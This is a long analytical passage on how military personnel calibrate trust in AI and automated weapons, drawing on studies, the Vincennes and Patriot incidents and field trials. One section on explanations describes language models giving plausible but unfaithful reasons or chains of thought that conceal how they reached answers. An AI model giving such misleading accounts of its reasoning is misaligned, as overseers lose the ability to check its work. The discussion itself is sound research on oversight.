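| Changed answer, adviser well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer, adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

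The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. They also paid attention to the adviser's history, changing their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser, while the public barely noticed the difference. (The percentages in the last two rows appear to be shares of all advised rounds, because each pair adds up to roughly that group's overall rate of changing answers. The true rates would then be about twice as high, with the same ratio between them.)

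Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-placed confidence. In real life a cadet should give more weight to a tested system, but the testing here was fictional, and the cadets had no way of knowing that. One sentence about testing was enough to sway trainee officers within seconds, before they had any experience of the adviser. This counts against the view that only operational experience can produce reliance. It also gives reason to doubt that reliance will follow quality, since the sentence worked even though no testing had been done.

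The two groups look the same on algorithm aversion, and Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them readier to take good advice. The figures are too weak to support much of a conclusion. Advice was correct in about half the rounds, so 45 per cent of all rounds is about nine-tenths of the rounds with correct advice. Distrust is very unlikely to explain all of these cases, since many people had presumably already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues accept that their measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own first answer.

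The practice scores suggest another explanation for the difference between the cadets and the public, which is that the cadets may have had better reason to trust their own answers. The public's score of 52 per cent is about what guessing between two answers would produce, even though the task was untimed, so some of them may not have understood it or may not have been trying. A person who is guessing loses almost nothing by taking advice. But if a cadet who is right 77 per cent of the time gives way whenever an adviser that answers at random disagrees, the cadet will swap a right answer for a wrong one in 77 per cent of those cases. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and still found a large gap, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill and a worse one of effort.

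The study has other limits too. Cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, so its training may not have caused the difference. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, they received only a tiny amount of course credit, and no lives were at stake. The public took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took it three years later. Kahn and colleagues respond that recognising a wing shape requires no knowledge of AI, which is fair, but attitudes to advice from an AI could still have shifted. Cadets are also not commanders. Horowitz, a co-author and former Pentagon official, said in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

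The cadets scored slightly higher than the public on general trust in AI, at 0.61 against 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet they followed its mistakes less often. This should worry anyone who measures trust with questionnaires. The cadets were also more excited about AI and more worried about its dangers. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than people, while the public clearly leaned towards agreeing.

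### When the system is nearly always right

Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Kahn and colleagues infer that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely. That goes a little further than the finding, which compares steady systems with erratic ones rather than good systems with bad ones. Erratic performance keeps users aware that a system can fail, which steady performance might not do even when the system is mediocre.

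Still, there is good reason to expect the same from accuracy itself, even if no one is lazy or irrational. Suppose an operator identifies 90 per cent of objects correctly by eye and works with software whose mistakes are independent of the operator's. The table shows, for 1,000 objects, which is right when they disagree.

| Software's accuracy | Disagreements in which the software is right | Disagreements in which the operator is right |
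|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 90 |
| 95% | 95 | 45 |
| 99% | 99 | 9 |
| 99.9% | 100 | 1 |

When the operator and the 90 per cent software disagree, the operator can conclude only that one of them has made a mistake. With the 99 per cent software, an operator who always gives way will be right in 11 out of 12 disagreements. Always giving way is sensible if the operator has no other evidence, but it lets through every mistake the software makes. An observer who looked only at those mistakes would call it automation bias. To do better, the operator needs further evidence about the particular object, such as a radio call or a second radar, and the effort of getting that evidence becomes harder to justify as the software improves.

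The operator also gets less practice at spotting mistakes and may become complacent, as Hawley and his colleagues warned. The arithmetic suggests that even an operator who never becomes complacent would catch fewer of the remaining errors.

A force might not mind poorly calibrated trust if its new system makes far fewer mistakes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an old system misidentifies 100 objects in every 1,000 and its suspicious crew catches 70 of the mistakes. A new system misidentifies ten, and its relaxed crew catches one. Nine mistakes now get through instead of 30, so everyone is safer even though the crew catches a much smaller share. The crew's weaker checking does much more harm when conditions change. If enemy jamming makes the new system misidentify 100 in every 1,000 as well, and the crew still catches only one in ten, 90 mistakes get through, three times as many as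 with the old system.

The aircraft experiments could not test errors of omission, but a medical experiment did. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants used software that warns of prescription mistakes. Correct warnings greatly reduced the number of errors. But when the software missed a mistake, participants tended to miss it too, and some acted on warnings that were clinically wrong. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, interruptions and harder tasks made no difference. The researchers concluded that users need to verify the advice, but reported that the remedies tried so far, including those aimed at verification, had achieved little.

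Newer software has not solved the problem. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised study in which physicians using an advanced language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses, even when the model was wrong. A doctor with a patient's notes has more time and more independent evidence than a Patriot crew did in 2003.

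### After a visible mistake

If long success makes people follow a system too readily, a visible failure may overcorrect them. In *Algorithm aversion* (2015), which Horowitz and Kahn cite, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had participants watch forecasts being made by an algorithm, a person, both or neither. Participants then chose whether the algorithm's or the person's future forecasts would determine their reward. Those who had watched the algorithm were less likely to choose it, even when they had just seen it do better than the person. They lost confidence in the algorithm more quickly than in a human who made the same mistake.

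In both Dietvorst's study and Lyell and Coiera's work, people who see errors rely on the system less. The two seem to contradict each other because Lyell and Coiera say that seeing errors makes people more careful, but relying on a system less is an improvement only if people relied on it too much before. Dietvorst's participants also had to make a single choice between the algorithm and the person, whereas a crew can trust the software on missiles and question it on aircraft, so it can become more careful without giving up the system.

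Commanders, however, often face the cruder choice, because they set a mode or a rule for a whole class of targets. The Air Force's restriction of Patriot in 2003 partly fits the Dietvorst pattern, although the Air Force also had sound reasons to fear for its pilots. With a very good system, reliance will probably grow for a long time and then drop suddenly, without the crew getting much better at spotting errors in either period.

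### Whether practice or expertise helps

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments and found complacency and automation bias in both experts and novices. This matters because defenders of the experience view could accept all the evidence above but reply that laboratory participants are novices. Parasuraman and Manzey define complacency as poor monitoring of an automated task, and it appears when other work competes for the operator's attention. Automation bias appears when people use imperfect decision aids. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, in teams or in individuals.

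If trained professionals still over-rely on a system, then experience with it does not guarantee well-placed trust, and a commander who waits for a crew to become experienced may find that its trust is still misplaced. Experience helps least with limited attention, because a skilled operator with three tasks still has to neglect two of them for a moment, and a reliable system looks like the safest thing to neglect.

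But Hawley's rule was to train people on difficult cases, which simple practice seldom provides. The review also counts against the evidence view, whose supporters hope that a briefing on a system's faults can replace experience. "Did not prevent" does not mean "did not reduce", and the West Point results are consistent with a reduction, since the cadets followed less wrong advice but still followed some. Training is worth having if it accounts for even part of that difference, but nobody has shown that it does.

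### USS Vincennes

The worst accident involving Aegis, the US Navy's counterpart to Patriot, happened while the system was supplying accurate data. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. Seven minutes later, the ship shot down the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

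The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructs those minutes from the ship's data tapes. The tapes show an aircraft climbing steadily inside a commercial air corridor, with its transponder sending a civilian code, but the crew told Captain Will Rogers that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship.

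The F-14 label came from a stray signal. An operator looking for the aircraft's transponder codes left the equipment pointed at the airfield instead of following the aircraft. It picked up a code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s, probably from a military aircraft on the ground. The code appeared only once, but the label remained. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the officer coordinating air defence accepted it because Iranian military aircraft were known to send both kinds of code. He had a sailor check the published flight timetable, but the sailor missed Flight 655, partly because the room was dark, the timetable involved a change of time zone and the flight was late.

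The report of a descent is harder to explain. A petty officer called out falling altitudes while his own screen showed them rising. The captain's main adviser on air defence passed this on without looking at the display in front of him. He later told investigators that the data had meant nothing to him because he "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. He was fully qualified and had served on the ship for five years, and Rogers had put him in that seat because he was the best air-defence officer on board. Long experience had given him well-founded trust in his colleagues, and he relied on it instead of checking his screen.

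Even the officers who endorsed the investigation disagreed about how much the false reports of a descent mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because the aircraft was heading for the ship and did not answer repeated warnings. Crowe had at first told the public that the aircraft was diving, outside its air corridor and flying at more than 500 miles per hour. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared these statements with the investigation's findings, which contradicted all three.

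The official investigation does not support two later accounts of the incident. In their 2024 report on automation bias, Kahn and colleagues wrote that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. The West Point paper says that the crew rejected this output, and uses the case as an example of the harm algorithm aversion can do. But Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that this remained a matter for human judgement. The system had the correct altitude and transponder code, but it did not identify the aircraft as civilian, so the crew had no such output to reject.

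Nothing in the official account suggests that the crew doubted Aegis, so aversion is a poor description of what happened. They acted against its altitude data because they failed to look at them. The mistake about the F-14 was closer to overtrust, since the crew relied too heavily on a single electronic reading. A survey of the crew's trust in Aegis the day before would not have predicted either error.

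The crew may well have read the screen. *Machine Failing* describes an account by Navy captain Kristen Ann Dotterway in which Aegis automatically changed the airliner's track number and gave the old number to an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who asked for the altitude under the old number would have received the correct altitude of the American aircraft, which was descending. The official report uses one track number for the airliner from its first detection on, and Ding treats Dotterway's account as unproven. A simpler suggestion is that someone mistook the shrinking distance for a shrinking altitude. The investigation's medical team thought stress had led the petty officer to see what he expected, but later researchers have questioned that explanation.

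According to several of these accounts, the display was at fault. Aegis showed altitude as a number without indicating whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings in their heads during a battle. In the 1970s, Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with earlier systems, had argued unsuccessfully for an indicator of climb or descent. After the shootdown, Crowe recommended that the Navy consider adding one to the captain's large screens. A more accurate radar would not have helped, because its data were already correct.

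### Reliance without discrimination

The strong form of the trust-lag claim is therefore wrong about reliance. Cadets gave more weight to an adviser after a single sentence about testing, and the Army's confidence in Patriot grew out of a six-week war. Crews are already inclined to believe good results, so a force that wants them to follow a better weapon sooner can probably get them to do so by reporting those results.

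The claim holds up better for calibrated trust. Higher accuracy did not by itself teach people to recognise when a system was wrong in any of these studies, and there are good reasons to think it makes those cases harder to learn. A commander may be right to hold back an improved weapon if the crew cannot yet tell when it fails, and the next improvement will not necessarily solve that problem.

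## Do explanations shorten the time needed?

An operator who has worked with a system for years may notice when one of its recommendations looks odd. Explanations might let a newcomer do the same. If the system shows why it recommended a target, the newcomer can judge that recommendation on its merits without knowing how earlier ones turned out. Commanders could then relax their restrictions after weeks instead of years.

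Explanations might have three effects that are easy to confuse. They might lead people to accept more of a system's advice, help them tell its good advice from its bad, or reduce the number of months a crew needs to calibrate its trust. If explanations only increased acceptance, a force would adopt the system sooner and let more of its mistakes through.

### What an explanation can be

The simplest explanation is evidence shown beside the recommendation, such as a radar track, a photograph or an intercepted call. A user who can read the evidence can check the conclusion directly, but still has to trust that the evidence is genuine and that nothing important is missing.

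A stated confidence level, such as 90 per cent, takes a second to read, but the user cannot check it against the case at hand. Its usefulness depends on how often the system is right when it displays that figure, so the user still needs a track record for the figure itself.

Highlights mark the parts of the input that most influenced the result. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), describes one common way to find them, in which software deletes or masks one word at a time and measures how much the model's output changes. Software can do the same with patches of a photograph. An officer might then notice that a classifier had reacted to the snow around a tank instead of the tank. Sun points out that scores for single words miss words that matter only in combination.

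Language models can also write out their reasons, either as a short justification given with the answer or as a "chain of thought" before it, in which the model works towards the answer step by step.

An explanation of any kind helps a user judge a recommendation only if it tends to look different when the system is wrong. Suppose software misidentifies 50 of every 1,000 objects, and its explanations look weak for 40 of those 50 and for 95 of the 950 it gets right. The chance of a mistake is then about 30 per cent when the explanation looks weak and about 1 per cent when it looks strong, compared with 5 per cent overall. A crew could concentrate on the 135 objects with weak explanations and catch most of the mistakes in its first week. If the explanations look equally good whether the system is right or wrong, the chance of a mistake stays at 5 per cent however carefully the crew reads them.

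### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

The most relevant military evidence comes from *Black Box Warfare*, published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July 2026. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross rebuilt the interface and functions of a real AI decision-support system for targeting, then ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The participants assessed proposed strikes using intelligence from either the AI system or human analysts. According to the University of Haifa's project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the researchers wanted to know whether people would defer to AI because it seemed objective and efficient, or prefer human analysts because they worried about AI's limits and about who would answer for its errors.

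Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants approved strikes more readily when human intelligence officers, rather than AI, had supplied the information, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Giving participants more detailed information eliminated the difference.

A reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a post that reproduces the paper's abstract, describes this detail as three points of source data shown with the strike scenarios in the second experiment. The abstract uses the term "explainable AI", but if the comment is right, participants mostly saw evidence about the target and learned little about how the algorithm worked. The result would then not apply directly to highlights or to a language model's written reasons.

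The result still gives some support to the view that evidence can replace experience. People who could see what a recommendation rested on stopped caring much whether it came from a person or a machine, and they didn't need months with the system first. Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's summary gives the size of the original gap, so it is hard to know how much reluctance the detail removed. If only the second experiment included the detail, other differences between the two experiments may also have helped close the gap.

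A closed gap also does not show that officers judged the targets better. Suppose 80 of 100 recommended strikes are sound, and extra detail raises the number that officers approve from 50 to 60. If the officers can tell good recommendations from bad, all ten extra strikes will be sound. If the detail just makes them more comfortable, they will approve the same number, but about two of the extra ten will be mistakes. The abstract does describe "more thoughtful evaluations" of the system's recommendations, but more thoughtful evaluations are not necessarily more accurate.

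For the same reason, the abstract may be wrong to call the original reluctance algorithm aversion. An officer may be right to hesitate when following an AI recommendation would kill many civilians.

Shereshevsky says the study found no evidence of automation bias, which he thinks legal scholars assume too readily. But an officer can prefer human analysts and still approve too many of the system's bad targets. People may also be more careful when researchers are watching. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024) recounts allegations from sources in the Israeli military that analysts spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's recommendations, though Kahn and colleagues think early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong.

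### More agreement or better judgement

To measure judgement, researchers have to know which advice is wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people in Germany and Austria judged, with advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. Three car experts had settled the right answers beforehand, and the researchers chose listings so that the AI was right 75 per cent of the time.

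Half the participants read short written reasons for the advice. Separately, half saw the AI's overall verdict along with its judgments based on the car's photographs alone and specifications alone. The table splits the same 240 people in each of these two ways.

| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No written reasons | 69.9% | 60.0% | 9.9 points |
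| Written reasons | 74.6% | 62.3% | 12.3 points |
| Overall verdict only | 69.8% | 58.1% | 11.7 points |
| Separate verdicts as well | 74.7% | 64.2% | 10.5 points |

Written reasons raised the share of correct decisions by about three percentage points by making people follow the AI more often. The slight improvement in the last column is too small to distinguish from chance. Accepting all of the advice would have scored 75 per cent, while the best group, which had both the reasons and the separate verdicts, scored 67 per cent.

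People who saw the separate verdicts caught fewer of the AI's mistakes, but their decisions were still correct about two percentage points more often because the AI was usually right. That gain is small enough to be chance. If the AI had been right only half the time and people had reacted the same way, the display would have lowered their accuracy by about 0.6 percentage points. An enemy who learns to jam a sensor could suddenly make the AI that unreliable.

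Seeing the separate verdicts affected people only when the verdicts agreed. In those cases, participants who saw them caught 25 per cent of the AI's mistakes, compared with 37.5 per cent among those who did not. Yet the researchers had arranged the listings so that agreement was no sign of accuracy, and both verdicts came from the same model, so they were less independent than they looked. An officer could easily be falsely reassured in the same way when a program's reading of a satellite image matches its reading of an intercepted message.

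Agreement among AI advisers also misled the question-answering teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026). Teams that started with the right answer abandoned it after AI advice only 1.7 per cent of the time, but more than 10 per cent of the time when the advisers agreed on a wrong answer. The features of an explanation that made people trust it differed from those that predicted a correct answer. A team's skill at answering questions did not predict its skill at using AI, so officers who know their own jobs well may not handle the software well.

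Written explanations can even draw people away from better evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren (2026) gave non-experts an AI's verdicts on factual claims and let them look up the underlying evidence. They used the evidence to check the AI throughout the experiment, but less often when they also had a written explanation. They went back to the evidence when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. This is a sensible way to save time, provided that people can tell when an explanation is bad.

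Some kinds of explanation have done better. *AI Knows Best* (2025) cites a study in which causal explanations helped people notice when an AI was wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites other studies in which people got better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice when they were shown how likely the advice was to be correct, how uncertain the system was, or where it tended to be accurate. Developers need a record of where the system has succeeded and failed to display such figures honestly. This sort of explanation therefore still depends on experience, but testers can gather that experience once on behalf of all crews.

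Accuracy can also improve without a matching rise in acceptance. In a controlled study for the National Intelligence University (2023), which educates American intelligence officers, experienced professionals were more accurate with AI that gave more explainable recommendations. Yet people who considered themselves experts engaged only grudgingly with the more sophisticated algorithms, so a survey of their enthusiasm would not have revealed the gain in accuracy.

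### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A language model's written reasons may not describe how it reached its answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer, and plausible if it makes sense to a reader. Sun warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation can give users unjustified confidence and hide the ways a model fails.

Suppose a model identifies a building as a command post and cites the antennas on the roof, but the identification was actually based on an old report in its files. An officer who looks at the photograph and finds no antennas will catch the problem. If the antennas are there, the officer will become more confident in a conclusion that rests on the old report and will have no reason to check the report's date.

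Models that take in both images and text are prone to a similar problem. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites research showing that they often answer from patterns in language and largely ignore the image, and that their accuracy does not reveal which source they used. A model could therefore describe the antennas correctly without having relied on them. Highlights may not fix this, because different explanation methods often conflict for the same model and input.

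A model may not have reached its answer through the reasoning in its chain of thought, although the chain looks more like a record because the model writes it before the answer. Researchers have devised several measures of how faithfully these chains reflect the model's reasoning, and part of Sun's thesis examines whether those measures are reliable. An armed force would therefore have trouble writing a faithfulness requirement into a contract and knowing that the supplier had met it.

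How much an explanation's unfaithfulness matters depends on how the officer uses it. To check one recommendation, the officer needs claims to compare with the photograph, and even an unfaithful explanation may point to useful evidence. But to learn the system's general weaknesses, the officer needs to know what it actually responds to, so unfaithful explanations would give the officer a wrong idea of those weaknesses.

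Explanations of strategic advice might become less helpful as AI improves. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that as an AI's strategies become more creative, the commanders who have to act on them find them harder to understand. A commander could receive an honest explanation of a brilliant plan and still be unable to follow it.

### Reading under fire

American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the attack on Iran, or one every 86 seconds, according to a Washington Post report cited by Georgia Tech (2026). If an officer needs two minutes to read the reasons for each target, reading them all takes about 33 hours, which three officers can share in a day. Checking the reasons against the original intelligence takes much longer. At half an hour per target, it would take 500 hours, or about 42 officers on 12-hour shifts. A large headquarters could probably find that many officers,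 but under pressure its staff may be tempted to count reading the reasons as checking them.

Some designs deliberately slow people down. "Cognitive forcing" makes users think before they accept advice, for example by having them commit to their own answer first. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites evidence that it reduces over-reliance but takes more effort. A targeting staff may be able to make that effort.

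An air-defence crew usually doesn't have time to read an explanation and check it. An operator who reads 240 words a minute would need all of ten seconds to read 40 words. A very short explanation would fit, such as "matches missile profile, no reply to identification query". But the crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 already had the missile symbol and the missing reply in front of them, and both accurately reported what the system had detected. An explanation that repeated them would only have made the crew more certain. The crew needed to know that the profile was broad enough to match a descending jet. The Army could have taught them that before the war, so they wouldn't have had to read it in the last ten seconds.

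### From better decisions to fewer months

Explanations could plausibly speed up learning itself by showing operators when software is right for a bad reason, such as correctly labeling a tank because of the snow around it. An operator who sees 200 recommendations a month may wait months for reliable software to make a mistake. But if the software is right for a bad reason one time in 50, explanations could show the operator four examples a month, each a warning of how the system may eventually fail. This works only if the explanations accurately reflect how the software reached its answers and someone tells the operator which reasons were bad.

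Feedback seems to matter. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies that compared people, AI and the two together. They measured the combination against whichever did better alone. The combination did better by 0.30 standard deviations when people saw explanations and then learned the right answer after each case, but worse by 0.31 when they saw explanations without learning the answers.

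The encouraging figure is uncertain. It rests on 24 results, compared with 148 for the discouraging one, and its margin of error runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so the studies that offered it may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

War is also a poor source of feedback. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) had 26 people play a naval game with two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defence. The players had 30 seconds for each decision and saw the consequences only over the following minutes. They changed their strategy more after bad games than after good ones, but often blamed the wrong adviser. A crew that fires at a distant track and never learns for certain what it hit gets even less feedback.

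The studies that Berger and colleagues collected were too short to show whether explanations would help a unit reach calibrated trust months sooner. A typical one was a single session of 30 decisions, with no practice or feedback. Only ten of the 74 gave any participants feedback, and only three of those tracked how people's use of AI changed from one decision to the next. Experiments like these can measure acceptance and, where the right answers are known, discrimination. An armed force could find out whether explanations save time by giving them to a random half of the units that receive a new system, then testing every unit each month on a mixture of right and wrong recommendations.

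## Can simulation, exercises and staged fielding replace combat experience?

How quickly people can learn about a weapon depends partly on how often they can use it. The 3/p rule requires 3,000 trials without a failure to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. One test site running ten trials a day needs 300 days to complete them, while thirty such sites need ten days. If new software arrives every month, only the thirty sites can finish testing one version before the next replaces it.

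The weak form of the trust-lag claim therefore requires a minimum number of trials, and a force can shorten the wait by paying to run more of them at once. The sites have to differ as real operations do, since thirty identical desert ranges would mostly repeat the same easy case. With thirty sites, the commander also has to accept results from the 29 that other people run.

A crew's skill doesn't add up in this way, so thirty operators with ten days of practice each don't equal one operator with 300 days. If a novice needs 5,000 hours to become an entry-level expert, adding sites will produce more experts, but it won't produce them sooner. Only better practice, or more hours of practice each week, can do that.

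The US Air Force has had few places to collect such experience. In the briefing *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith*, Javorsek (2022), the colonel who then led operational testing of the F-35 fighter, compared the Air Force's plans with the car industry's. Carmakers were taking 20 years, thousands of vehicles and hundreds of millions of miles to get from partial to full automation. The Air Force hoped to do the same with one modified F-16, two small jets and very few flight hours. Javorsek asked how many hours the Air Force had, citing an estimate that a self-driving car must drive 275 million miles to be shown to be as trustworthy as a human driver.

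His answer was to turn whole squadrons of crewed aircraft into test aircraft, with pilots supervising the software. If each aircraft flies 250 hours a year, one aircraft needs 12 years to collect 3,000 hours, while a squadron of 24 needs six months.

Javorsek wanted to judge progress by hours per disengagement, the average time between pilot takeovers. This is easy to count, but it depends on the pilot as well as the software. A pilot who becomes complacent takes over less often, so the figure improves even if the software does not.

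### What F-16 pilots learned from other pilots

Researchers have tracked trust in the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) over several years, and thousands of flights have tested the system. It predicts when an F-16 is about to hit the ground, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at the last moment unless the pilot overrides it. Lockheed Martin, one of its developers, says on its *Auto GCAS* page that the system drew on nearly three decades of research and entered service in late 2014.

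*Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarises a study of about 500 F-16 pilots that Lyons and colleagues at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) ran from 2015 to 2018.

| Year of study | Surveyed | Interviewed | Trust in the system | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 142 | 168 | Highly variable, moderate at best | about 10% |
| Second | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | about 20% |
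| Third | 77 | 103 | Very high and universal | about 34% |

The activation rate appears to be the share of pilots who had experienced the system taking over. If so, about two-thirds of the pilots in the third year trusted it without having experienced this themselves, though they had heard about the aircraft it saved. Lyons identified the tipping point as the rescue of a student pilot, which the cockpit display recorded on video. The video probably shows the incident that Lockheed describes, in which a student fainted during a high-speed manoeuvre and regained consciousness as the F-16 pulled itself out of its dive.

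These pilots did learn from other units' results, but the results influenced them out of proportion to what they proved. One rescue is weak evidence of how often a system fails. A log of thousands of uneventful flights would have been better evidence, but the pilots would not have shared it with each other. A video of Auto GCAS causing a crash might have destroyed their trust just as quickly.

In training, instructors also had pilots use a related function that performs a recovery on request, so the pilots could learn how the manoeuvre felt without coming close to a crash.

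Commanders seem to have limited the use of Auto GCAS at first. In the first year, some units flew with it switched off, and some turned it off for formation flying. By the third year, it was part of the pilots' curriculum. The trust lag lasted two or three years and ended without the system having to be proven in combat.

Better performance probably helped to end it. Lyons called performance the main driver of trust in the second year, and the researchers passed their findings to engineers, who used them to improve the system. This counts somewhat against the strong form of the trust-lag claim, which holds that improvement cannot shorten the wait. But the improvements came at the same time as the stories and the practice, so the study cannot show how much each contributed.

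It is also hard to tell whether the pilots' trust was well placed. In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) concluded from the first year's interviews that pilots generally trusted the system appropriately, with some healthy scepticism. Moderate trust may have been right for a new system with early errors. By the third year trust was very high, but Lyons's summary includes no test of whether pilots could recognise when the system might fail. The number of survey respondents had also fallen by nearly half, and pilots who disliked the system may have been less willing to keep responding.

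Lockheed credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, while AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Both pages are undated, but Lockheed's appears to be from about 2019, so the current total may well be higher.

Few weapons will earn trust as easily as automatic ground-collision avoidance. No enemy is trying to deceive the system with decoys, and an unconscious pilot has nothing to lose by letting the computer fly. Its rescues are also unmistakable, whereas an air-defence crew that correctly holds its fire has no dramatic video to show, because the friendly jet simply lands.

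### Good scores and low trust at Fort Carson

The US Army got a very different result with armed robotic vehicles. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2020 trial at Fort Carson, Colorado, in which soldiers in a crewed vehicle controlled uncrewed armed vehicles. The soldiers trained in simulation and then on the real vehicles before firing live ammunition.

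The results cover four crews with seven engagements each. A crew needed 70 points out of 100 to qualify in an engagement, and the crews did so in 23 of the 28. The least experienced crew accounted for four of the five failures, mostly because it was slow to find and destroy its targets.

The soldiers' trust was much lower than their scores. On a scale from 1 to 7, the operators who drove the robots rated the robots' trustworthiness at 1.57 on average, and the gunners rated it at 3.50. The operators rated the robots' autonomous capability at 1.43, and the gunners rated it at 2.00. The soldiers did many tasks by hand and were slow to adopt the technology, even after substantial training.

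The low ratings may have been accurate, even though they look like a trust lag. The vehicles were at an early stage of development, their displays had technical faults, and safety limits restricted their speed when they drove themselves. Because the soldiers did so much by hand, their gunnery scores partly reflect how well people can compensate for a robot's shortcomings.

Opinions seem to have spread within these crews too. The gunners had a low opinion of the self-driving function although they never used it, and Brewer and colleagues suggest that they may have picked up that opinion from the operators. Distrust of one system may not extend to similar ones, however. In PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, Lyons said that he and his colleagues had found no sign that fighter pilots' bad experiences with one technology affected their view of similar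 ones, though he wanted others to repeat the study.

A later Army programme tried to measure trust at every step from tabletop exercises to live fire. In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, including a wargame, a virtual battlefield and mock battles with real equipment. They took the mistakes that soldiers and machines had made in the early exercises and built them into the virtual battlefield, so that later participants would face them too.

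For the live event, they assigned 18 soldiers to three groups whose drones varied in how well they performed. This is close to the experiment needed to inform the debate, since it could show whether soldiers' trust follows a weapon's performance, but it ended when all three drones had broken. An armed four-legged robot also malfunctioned, and only four of its six soldiers could adjust its sights and finish a round of practice.

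Mezzacappa and colleagues also doubted whether the questionnaire clearly measured trust, because one group of answers made little statistical sense. They were still analysing the rest of the data when they published.

Spare drones might have saved the live event. The columnist Joey Gagnard argues in The Cipher Brief's *A Path to Understanding Autonomy in Defense Technology* that commanders cannot get comfortable with systems they are afraid to lose. He wants equipment cheap enough for the thousands of training runs that he thinks trust requires. That is realistic for small drones, but much less so for a Patriot interceptor.

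### From simulated dogfights to the X-62A

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, made trust the aim of its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme. The programme began with dogfights, or close-range combat between aircraft. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), a paper by one of the competing teams, explains that human pilots must master these basic manoeuvres before they advance to harder missions. DARPA applied the same order to the software.

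Eight teams entered the 2020 AlphaDogfight Trials, which took place entirely in simulation. The winning AI then beat a graduate of the Air Force's elite weapons school 5–0. Javorsek credited the AI's superior aiming and decision-making.

DARPA had planned to try the software next in smaller aircraft, but went directly to the X-62A, a modified F-16 that can run different AI pilots. The programme's manager, Ryan Hefron, said this saved a year or more (DARPA, 2023). A safety pilot on board could take over if anything went wrong, which made skipping the smaller aircraft less risky.

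The aircraft flew 21 times between December 2022 and September 2023, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). DARPA announced in *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) that these tests included the first real dogfights between an AI-flown F-16 and one with a human pilot. The people on board the AI-flown jet never had to take over. The Air Force had historically prohibited machine learning on such flights as too risky, according to Edwards Air Force Base.

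Even so, 21 flights without a takeover rule out only takeover rates above about 13 per cent per flight. Officials also declined to say how many of the dogfights the AI won. Hefron said the flights were meant to show that the Air Force could test such software safely. They are good evidence of that, but much weaker evidence of how the software would perform in a war.

ACE also looked for ways to measure trust without questionnaires. Aerospace Testing International's *AI-fighter pilot to be tested this year after successful simulations* describes how test pilots flew in an L-29 training jet at the University of Iowa while sensors recorded their physical responses. The pilot is supposed to manage the wider battle while the AI flies, so a pilot who keeps looking up to check on the AI presumably does not trust it much.

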